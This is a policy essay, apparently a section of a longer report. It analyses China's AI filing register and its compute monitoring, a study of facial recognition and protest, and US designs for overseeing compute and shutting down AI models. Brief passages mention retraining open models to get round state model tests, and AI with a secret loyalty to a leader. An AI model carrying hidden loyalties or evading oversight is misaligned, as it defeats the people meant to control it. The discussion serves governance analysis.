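If alignment is easy, these tests would be easier to pass. The methods that teach a model to refuse to help with a weapon can also teach it the approved account of a historical event, and a more reliable model would depart from that account less often.

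By October 31, 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed a national filing, according to the CAC notice *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Another 955 applications had completed a simpler registration with local offices, open to products that call a model someone else has already filed. At the end of 2025, the totals were 748 filings and 435 registrations, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Every product has to display the name and filing number of the model it uses.

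The notice doesn't include the number of rejections. According to Briefly, a company applies to its local CAC office, which forwards the application to the central office for approval, and only approved products appear in the register. Officials can warn a provider that breaks the interim measures and order it to make corrections. If it refuses or the breach is serious, they can suspend the service.

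Specialists disagree about whether this amounts to a license. ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* quotes the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, who reports that many companies now only have to register their security assessments with local offices. Matt Sheehan writes that in practice regulators began treating registration more like licensing. Zhang's description may fit applications built on a filed model, while Sheehan's may fit companies that want to launch their own model.

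### A national computing network

The second system began with "Eastern Data, Western Computing", a 2022 program to move data-center work from the crowded coast to inland regions with cheaper land and electricity. It now has eight national hubs and three zones where planners coordinate data centers with the power supply, according to 第一财经's *全国一体化算力网加快构建 20余家算力调度主体入驻* (2026). The five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 adds a national integrated computing network that would link data centers so customers in one region could use spare chips in another.

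*截至7月底我国智算总规模达到245万PFLOPS* (高 and 向, 2026) reports that China had 2.45 million PFLOPS of AI computing capacity at the end of July 2026. One PFLOPS is about the speed of one H100, so the total equals roughly 2.5 million H100s. On paper, China had about 1.4 times the compute that OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. The industry ministry, which counts separately, reported 2.19 million PFLOPS for the end of June, 177 percent more than a year earlier.

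How much of this computing capacity the state directs depends on whether directing means choosing where it is built, monitoring it, or deciding who may use it. More than 85 percent is in the hubs and zones the government chose, and a national platform monitors 59 percent, or 1.45 million PFLOPS. Neither figure measures state ownership, and monitoring a data center is much weaker than deciding who may use it. More than 20 organizations that match customers with available chips joined the platform in August, but it is still officially called a trial.

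The industry ministry runs a different platform, which connected all 31 provincial-level regions by September. *我国实现一体化算力统筹监测* (林, 2026) reports that more than 200 providers sell compute through the platform's online marketplace and that over 10,000 users have registered. Its stated purpose is to find out what hardware exists and use it better, but it could also help a government find out who rents compute.

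The state does most of its steering with money. Shanghai's economic and information technology commission (上海市经济信息化委, 2026) offers vouchers that help companies in the city pay for rented chips, calls to AI models and training data. The chips must come from an unaffiliated provider, so a company can't collect the subsidy by renting from its own affiliate. The state-owned Bank of China plans to provide at least 300 billion yuan in financing for the computing industry by 2030, according to 经济参考报's *全国一体化算力监测落地 算力网建设提速* (2026).

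China's government can influence which chipmakers succeed by attaching conditions to public money, without a law that restricts what private buyers do with their own. Reuters reported in November 2025, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told new data centers with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30 percent complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them. The requirement also makes useful compute scarcer. 虎嗅网's *全国500座智算中心* (2026), a commentary, puts the yearly output of the main Chinese production lines at about 2.6 million AI chips and demand for Chinese chips at more than 4.2 million.

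### How much of it is idle?

Estimates of idle capacity range widely, partly because people measure different things.

| Measure | Share in use | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Data-center racks with equipment installed, June 2026 | 71.4 percent | Industry ministry |
| Available AI chip-hours that customers used, 2025 | 36.8 percent | China Academy of Information and Communications Technology |
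| Average use of AI data centers | About 30 percent | Research arm of the server maker Inspur |
| Average productivity of AI chips | Under 30 percent | A Tencent Cloud manager |

The first figure comes from 新华社's *我国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS* (2026) and covers every kind of data center. It is compatible with the other figures because a rack can be full of servers that nobody is using.

The Tencent estimate is less alarming than it looks. 虎嗅网's *警惕算力泡沫* (2026) explains that it multiplies the chips' average speed, 60 percent of their potential, by their average load, 50 percent, to get 30 percent. By that method, a cluster that trained a model day and night at 40 percent of full speed, a normal rate, would count as 60 percent wasted.

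The academy's figure probably covers only part of the country's chips. The academy counted about 3.8 billion available chip-hours in 2025, which is what 434,000 chips would provide if they ran all year. But the industry ministry's numbers imply that China already had the equivalent of about 800,000 H100s in mid-2025. Most Chinese chips are slower than an H100, so the actual number of chips was probably higher still. The count may leave out the large companies' own clusters, which are busy. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors that almost no card in its cloud was idle.

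China has a shortage of advanced compute and a surplus of weaker hardware. Liang (2026), in *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short*, attributes the surplus to incompatible software, poor scheduling and a mismatch between supply and demand. Local politics made it worse, because superiors judge local officials by how much they invest and how many racks and PFLOPS they install, while customers care about price and reliability. One county in Shandong planned a 1.5 billion yuan computing center. The planning commission has since tightened the rules for new large centers.

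China's surplus compute may be of limited use to the state. A thousand chips with slow connections and bad software may train a model no faster than 200 well-run ones, according to 观察者网's *中国算力过剩是个伪命题，但比它更危险的事正在发生* (2026). A government that counts PFLOPS can therefore overestimate how much useful computing it controls.

### Does either system strengthen the party?

Sheehan and Du note that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) publishes only a limited version of the filings in its algorithm registry and doesn't invite citizens to judge whether an algorithm is biased. The government decides what counts as security and risk, so the Communist Party is the final arbiter. They also expect the registry to become more useful, because officials who know which algorithms exist can work out what to demand next. China's early internet controls also looked clumsy, and officials tightened them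 as they learned.

The same rules also protect consumers. They forbid companies from using customers' habits to charge them unfairly different prices, require a way to turn off personalized recommendations, and limit what children can see and for how long. Other provisions respond to public anger about delivery apps that pushed drivers to rush dangerously. These protections are real and probably make the system more popular, but they don't reduce the party's control over political content, since the same agency enforces both the protections and the political controls.

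The evidence that the computing programs strengthen the party is much weaker. Officials say the programs are meant to save electricity, fill empty data centers and help small companies, and the sources on them describe no case in which the government cut off a critic's compute. The government has little need to do that, because the police can arrest a dissident for publishing what a model wrote.

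Control over compute could be more useful against large companies, though the party has other ways to restrain them that don't involve chips. In November 2020, for example, financial regulators halted the enormous share sale of Ant Group days after Jack Ma, who founded Alibaba and controlled Ant, publicly criticized them.

### Facial recognition and protest

The best statistical evidence that AI helps the party stay in power is about surveillance. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) examines whether unrest leads Chinese police to buy facial recognition and whether the purchases reduce later unrest, but it doesn't cover control over compute.

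The researchers took 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 from a database of news reports. They also searched almost three million government contracts and found about 28,000 between security agencies and companies that make facial-recognition AI. In one 2018 contract, a city police department in Heilongjiang ordered a system that could cover at least 30 million people.

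The researchers then compared each prefecture, a unit of local government, with itself over time. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, police purchases of facial-recognition AI rose by 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter. By the study's averages, roughly 18 more incidents were followed by 0.7 more contracts, in prefectures that normally signed 1.7 a quarter.

Something else, such as a growing local economy, might raise both unrest and purchases, so the researchers looked only at unrest they could predict from the weather combined with protests elsewhere in China. A thunderstorm can keep protesters at home, but it gives the police no obvious reason to buy software. The estimate rose from 0.20 to between 0.35 and 0.38. However, the method involves some random sampling, and the median over 100 repetitions was 0.24, so the true effect may be closer to the original estimate.

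The purchases appear to have curbed unrest. Weather that would normally bring people out had less effect on unrest in prefectures whose police had already accumulated more of this AI. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no such effect, which suggests that the police systems were responsible rather than general wealth or modernity. Police departments that bought more of these systems also hired fewer people afterwards and shifted toward desk jobs, which is a small step toward a government that needs fewer people to enforce its orders.

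The companies also benefited. A company whose first government contract followed unrest produced about ten more software products within two years, an increase of 49 percent, many of them for commercial customers. It was also about three times as likely to start exporting. The government's purchases gave it better tools of control and helped pay for the development of later ones.

Beraja and colleagues don't claim that China's political stability depends mainly on AI, and their contract data end in 2019, before modern chatbots. The news reports they use can also miss censored incidents, though the results were similar for more and less sensitive kinds of unrest. Even so, the study is a warning about easy alignment, because the software helped the government by doing what its buyers wanted. Compute limits would not have stopped those buyers, because they were the state's own police and facial-recognition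 models of that period needed far less training compute than any threshold now in force.

### Limits on central control

Companies hold much of China's most useful compute. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) maps more than 1,000 data centers with over 60 operators and more than 24 gigawatts of combined capacity. The largest cloud company leases a fifth of that capacity. Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance, Huawei and the three state-owned telephone companies run some of the busiest AI clusters. Private ownership offers less protection from the state in China than in the United States, as the government's treatment of Ant Group showed, but officials still depend on these companies' engineers to make the hardware useful.

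Some of China's compute is also outside the country. Johor, a Malaysian state next to Singapore, has attracted $49 billion in data center investment, about a third of it with Chinese backing. ByteDance alone has invested more than $2.1 billion. The monitoring platforms in Beijing don't cover these machines, although American rules on renting chips to Chinese companies may cover them.

Local governments also compete with one another. *Backlash vs boom* (Chen, 2026) describes towns and counties that have beaten major cities to new data centers. This rivalry wasted money on empty buildings, but a company at odds with one local government can often find another that wants its investment. It cannot avoid a decision by the central leadership this way.

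Open weights weaken central control further. Chinese developers have published some of the strongest open models, only months behind the best closed ones, and users can retrain them to undo the political answers that help models pass the CAC's tests. The registers don't cover people who use a model privately, so they also do little to stop a fraudster or hacker who runs one at home.

### The planned AI law

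China still has no single national law on AI (财新网, *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法*, 2026). On November 3, 2026, Wang Ruomeng, an official at the planning commission, said the government would speed up work on one (the fullest account of his remarks is in 周, *如何应对人工智能就业替代风险*, 2026). The government also plans legislation on data, computing power and algorithms, as well as safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. Developers would have to disclose risks promptly and report incidents and security flaws.

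This could bring the two systems closer, since standards for the whole life cycle would presumably cover training as well as public release. But Wang announced no compute threshold. He spoke of laws to secure data, computing power and algorithms as shared resources, which sounds more like a promise to supply them than a limit on their use. He also promised trial zones with looser rules and better technology for tracing people who misuse AI. The same technology that could help a deepfake victim find the video's maker could also help police find the author of a satirical video.

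### What carries over to states with courts and elections

China's system is useful as an example of how state controls over compute develop, but it can't settle whether they entrench a government, because the Communist Party had already ruled alone for more than 70 years when the monitoring began.

If Sheehan is right, officials turned a duty to register into something like a license without a new law, by making companies wait for approval. Courts can prevent this if the statute says what officials may test, how long they may take and what happens if they miss the deadline. Courts can do less when a rule is vague, because a judge would struggle to decide whether an app has the power to mobilize society. A compute threshold may be a crude measure of danger, but a judge can check whether a training run exceeded 10^26 FLOP, which leaves officials much less room to single out a critic.

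Other countries could copy the monitoring platforms more easily than the registers. The platforms don't depend on one-party rule, and an elected government could build the same thing for the same economic reasons. Its successors would inherit the records. Rules would determine whether the police or the president's staff could search those records, and legislators are more likely to write such rules carefully before the system exists than after they have come to rely on it.

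American police also buy facial recognition, but voters and their representatives can object. San Francisco's elected supervisors banned its use by the police and other city agencies in 2019. People in Heilongjiang had no such vote on the system planned to cover 30 million of them.

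## Which forms of oversight limit both companies and governments?

San Francisco's supervisors could ban facial recognition because they didn't take orders from the police who wanted it. Similarly, oversight of compute can limit a government only if someone outside the president's chain of command holds part of the power. How much that independence matters depends on whether the power is to see how compute is used, to allocate it or to enforce rules on it.

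### Knowledge, favors and an off switch

Visibility gives an overseer information. A president who learns that a critic rents 5,000 chips still has to act on it, and the act may be illegal or attract attention. Allocation lets an overseer grant favors. An official can keep a company waiting for chips without ever refusing it, much as Mexican governments did with newsprint. Enforcement lets an overseer shut chips off, which does damage immediately.

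The danger rises in that order mainly because courts are slow. In Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, a judge took about a month to suspend the government's orders. In a month, a company with a reporting duty has to do some paperwork. A company that gets no new chips loses about a tenth of its share of the world's compute, if total compute keeps growing at its recent rate (3.3^(1/12) ≈ 1.10). If officials shut down a company's models, it can't serve any customers, and many will have moved to a competitor before the judge rules.

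Records can sometimes be more dangerous than an off switch, partly because they last for years. For example, a customer register held by a political police force is more dangerous than an off switch that only a judge can use.

One office doesn't need all three powers. An enforcer needs information, but an inspector doesn't need an off switch, and a public computing center can give researchers chips without inspection powers or an off switch. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, a bill described by the Office of Rep. Whitesides, is mostly about gathering information. It would direct CAISI, the government's AI testing center, to track how well AI systems can develop their successors. The drawback of separate offices is that an inspector who discovers a plot has to persuade another office to stop it.

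### Four arrangements

| Who oversees compute | Outside misuser | Company leader | Head of government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive agency | Partly: it can act quickly against large renters, but not against open models on private machines | Yes, if it has good inspectors and the leader isn't the president's ally | No: the president can replace whoever runs it |
| Independent regulator answering to the legislature | Partly: it has the same blind spot and less direct access to police and intelligence | Yes: it can inspect a company that the president wants to protect | Partly: it can expose abuse, but legislators have to act on what it finds |
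| Several bodies that must agree | Weakly: an attack may be over before they decide | Partly: they are hard to deceive all at once, but the leader needs only one to block action | Mostly: the president has to control all of them |
| International oversight | Weakly: it can close gaps between countries for large renters, but can't watch small users | Partly: inspectors can find a large project, but rely on the home government to stop it | Partly: it can reveal a secret national project, but hardly protects domestic critics |

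The White House already runs something close to the first arrangement. An order from President Trump gives federal agencies up to 30 days to test new models before broad release. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, notes that nobody knows what happens if the agencies haven't finished by then, or still disagree with the developer about how to fix a flaw. The criteria are also largely secret. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to obtain them (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The government then released 132 pages, but these revealed the framework only "very partly", according to the cognitive scientist Marcus (2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). Without the criteria, outsiders can't tell whether officials hold a critic's model to the same standard as an ally's.

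Without an AI law, officials can still improvise with older powers, so the problem remains. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) warns that officials can use some of these powers against a company without due process.

An independent regulator needs protection from dismissal, which is weaker in practice than in statute in the United States. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission, although the statute allows removal only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct. The head of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, is better protected because he serves a 15-year term and only Congress can remove him. But in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court held that an officer whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws. An American overseer who answers to Congress can therefore inspect and report,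 but probably can't order a shutdown.

Choosing between one decision-maker and several involves a trade-off. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each official or body would independently approve 90 percent of justified shutdowns and 20 percent of abusive ones.

| Who can order a shutdown | Justified shutdowns that go ahead | Abusive shutdowns that go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| One official | 90 percent | 20 percent |
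| Either of two officials, acting alone | 99 percent | 36 percent |
| Any two of three bodies | 97 percent | 10 percent |
| Three bodies, all of which must agree | 73 percent | 1 percent |

Requiring unanimity nearly eliminates abuse but blocks more than a quarter of the justified shutdowns. A two-thirds rule allows less abuse than a single official and blocks fewer justified shutdowns. These gains depend on the bodies being independent. If one party leader chooses the members of all three, they will tend to decide alike, and the result will be closer to the first row.

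The second row gives a reason not to let more agencies shut down AI systems. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* describes a bipartisan bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems it considers capable of catastrophic harm. If Congress also gave the Commerce Department a similar power, a president would need only one of the two departments to cooperate to shut a system down.

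International inspections can give other countries warning, but they require the host government's permission. North Korea expelled the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors in December 2002 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The expulsion gave other governments nearly four years' warning, but they failed to prevent the test.

### Three bills in Congress

As of December 4, 2026, none of the three major proposals before Congress for regulating frontier AI had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

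| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer |
| Who evaluates | Independent private organizations | Independent private organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Federal control before release | No binding safety standards | Approval of each advanced model | Binding standards, with tests before internal use as well |
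| Who can block a model | Commerce Department | Commerce Department | Commerce Secretary |
| Status | Revised version of a July bill | Introduced in the Senate | Discussion draft |

In all three, a department whose head the president can dismiss holds the power to order a shutdown. They differ more in who produces the evidence. Under the July version of FRONTIER, licensed private organizations would judge whether a developer's safety framework was adequate, and Commerce would intervene only against an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. A president who wanted to shut down a critic would then have to explain why the evaluators had found nothing wrong. But Commerce would set the criteria for licensing those evaluators, so it could put pressure on them. They would also have broad immunity from lawsuits, except for death or serious injury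 caused by willful misconduct, according to PolicyRisk's summary.

SAFE protects better against a company leader. Its evaluators would already be inside the company and would test models before the company used them internally, which is when a chief executive might have exclusive access. It is weaker against a president, because the evaluators and the person who controls the off switch would both work for the executive branch.

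SAFE would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow, or limit the "inputs to the development of frontier models", which presumably include compute. Officials could apply these limits selectively. If they let one company's compute only double in a year while its rivals' grew 3.3-fold, its compute relative to theirs would fall by about 39 percent. Easy alignment would remove most of the need for such limits, as it would for Amodei's waiting period, but officials would keep the power to impose them unless Congress repealed it or gave it an expiry date.

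The timetable makes this worse. Hashim and colleagues report that the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, while most of the other measures would wait 18 months. Until then, the secretary would have the most dangerous power, but courts and rivals would lack most of the standards for judging its use.

Developers could probably appeal in all three cases. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 lets a company challenge a final agency order as arbitrary, unless another law rules that out. SAFE's sponsors promise "due process" as well as civil penalties, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). An appeal is much more useful if the law sets a deadline for the judge. A developer can sue over an order, but members of the public would find it hard to sue over the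 department's decision to spare a friend of the president.

FRONTIER's July version relies on Congress and the states to notice that kind of favoritism. Under the bill, GAO would report yearly to two congressional committees, and both federal and state officials would enforce the law (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). In the June draft behind the bill, state attorneys general could also choose to receive all the non-public information that developers disclosed, so that the federal government "isn't a single point of failure" (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). Most state attorneys general are elected separately, and they come from both parties. Of the three designs, this one has the best protection against selective enforcement, though a yearly report is slow when a few months can decide who leads. A state attorney general could sue a developer whom the federal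 government ignored, but couldn't lift an unfair federal order.

The public would see much less. PolicyRisk reports that the July bill exempts assessment reports and their supporting material from public-records requests. The exemption protects trade secrets and unfixed security flaws, but it also makes it harder for journalists to compare how officials treat different companies.

All three sponsors have only until January 3, 2027, when the current Congress ends, to get their bills passed. Any bill that hasn't passed by then has to start again in the new Congress, where Democrats will control both houses. Republican Jay Obernolte was the lead sponsor of the July version of FRONTIER, but he isn't formally a sponsor of Trahan's revision. SAFE, whose text came out on December 2, has one Republican backer.

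### Guarding against the overseer

Reports to Congress protect the opposition only if its members get them too. Forethought's proposal to share information and access with all the main parties has a precedent in American intelligence law. A president who orders a covert operation normally has to inform the intelligence committees of both houses, but in extraordinary cases may inform only eight leaders, four from each party. The government could tell a similar group which AI projects it had approved, stopped or kept for itself. More people could then leak the secrets, and eight busy politicians may not understand what they are told, so they would need technical staff who don't report to the agency.

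Equal treatment is easier to enforce when an agency has to publish its criteria and the time each decision took. Suppose ten companies apply for the same permission, five of them friendly to the president and five critical. If the five critics wait longest, the probability of that happening by chance is

1 / C(10, 5) = 1/252, or about 0.4 percent.

This wouldn't prove bias, because the critics' applications might have been more complicated, but it would give a judge good reason to ask the agency for its files. An agency can avoid having to explain its decision times by keeping them secret.

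Expiry dates work only if the person using a power can't renew it alone. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979, and presidents of both parties have extended it for more than four decades. The law requires annual renewal, but a president can do this alone by issuing a notice. A power to halt AI models would be much harder to keep if both houses of Congress had to vote to renew it every two years.

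Governments can also buy AI from several developers and use one supplier's systems to check another's. A secret loyalty in one model would then affect only part of the government. Using several suppliers doesn't help if the government demands the same obedience from all of them, so purchasing rules also have to require that AI systems put the law above the president's orders. Congress could also set some limits by law. The Office of Sen. Adam Schiff's *Schiff Introduces Comprehensive Legislation to Enact Commonsense Guardrails* (2026) describes a bill that would restrict the Defense Department's use of AI in lethal strikes and domestic mass surveillance. These are close to the two uses that Anthropic refused to allow.

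Controls built into chips need particular care because they could put an off switch inside every data center. Aarne and Petrie distinguish two kinds of international agreement based on such hardware. In a verification-based agreement, the chips help owners prove what they have done. In a ruleset-based agreement, the chips enforce rules automatically and accept new rules that carry the right cryptographic signature. Whoever holds the signing key to a ruleset could switch off a rival's computers remotely. Splitting the key among five countries and requiring three to sign would prevent any one country from doing this alone. Open standards would let each country inspect the design and buy compatible chips from more than one manufacturer, though inspectors would still have to check that the manufactured chips matched the design.

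Every added check takes time. A model can break into a well-defended network within hours, and a court or a committee can't decide that fast. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argued that Anthropic's leaked draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it already was, because the government would first need a judge's approval. A better compromise would let one official order a halt that lapsed after a few days unless a court confirmed it. The government could still act immediately in an emergency, and a company targeted for criticizing the government would lose days of business instead of a month or more.

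Deadlines can also fail if the overseer has too few people. Under a developer's blueprint that the Institute for Security and Technology reviewed, CAISI has to test each model before release, but a model's developer may release it if CAISI runs out of time. The rule therefore works only if CAISI has the staff and tools to finish its tests by the deadline, and a hostile president could weaken it by cutting CAISI's budget, without repealing it.

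### A president who ignores the rules

A leader set on keeping power might disregard the court, withhold the reports and keep the emergency order in force. South Korea faced this risk on the night of December 3, 2024, when President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Lawmakers climbed fences to get in, and within about three hours all 190 present voted to lift it. Many soldiers held back from using force. Yoon gave in before dawn, and the Constitutional Court removed him from office the following April.

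The rules mattered because they gave everyone a clear signal. The assembly could end martial law without the president's consent, so after the vote each officer knew which orders were illegal. A compute law can give a similarly clear signal if emergency orders expire on a fixed date or if refusing to admit inspectors is itself a violation. Engineers at a cloud company would then know that they could lawfully turn the machines back on.

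Even so, the vote in Seoul depended on soldiers hesitating, and so did the failure of the 1991 Moscow coup. AI loyal to the president would not hesitate, so rules about whom government AI obeys have to be in force before the army and the police rely on it.
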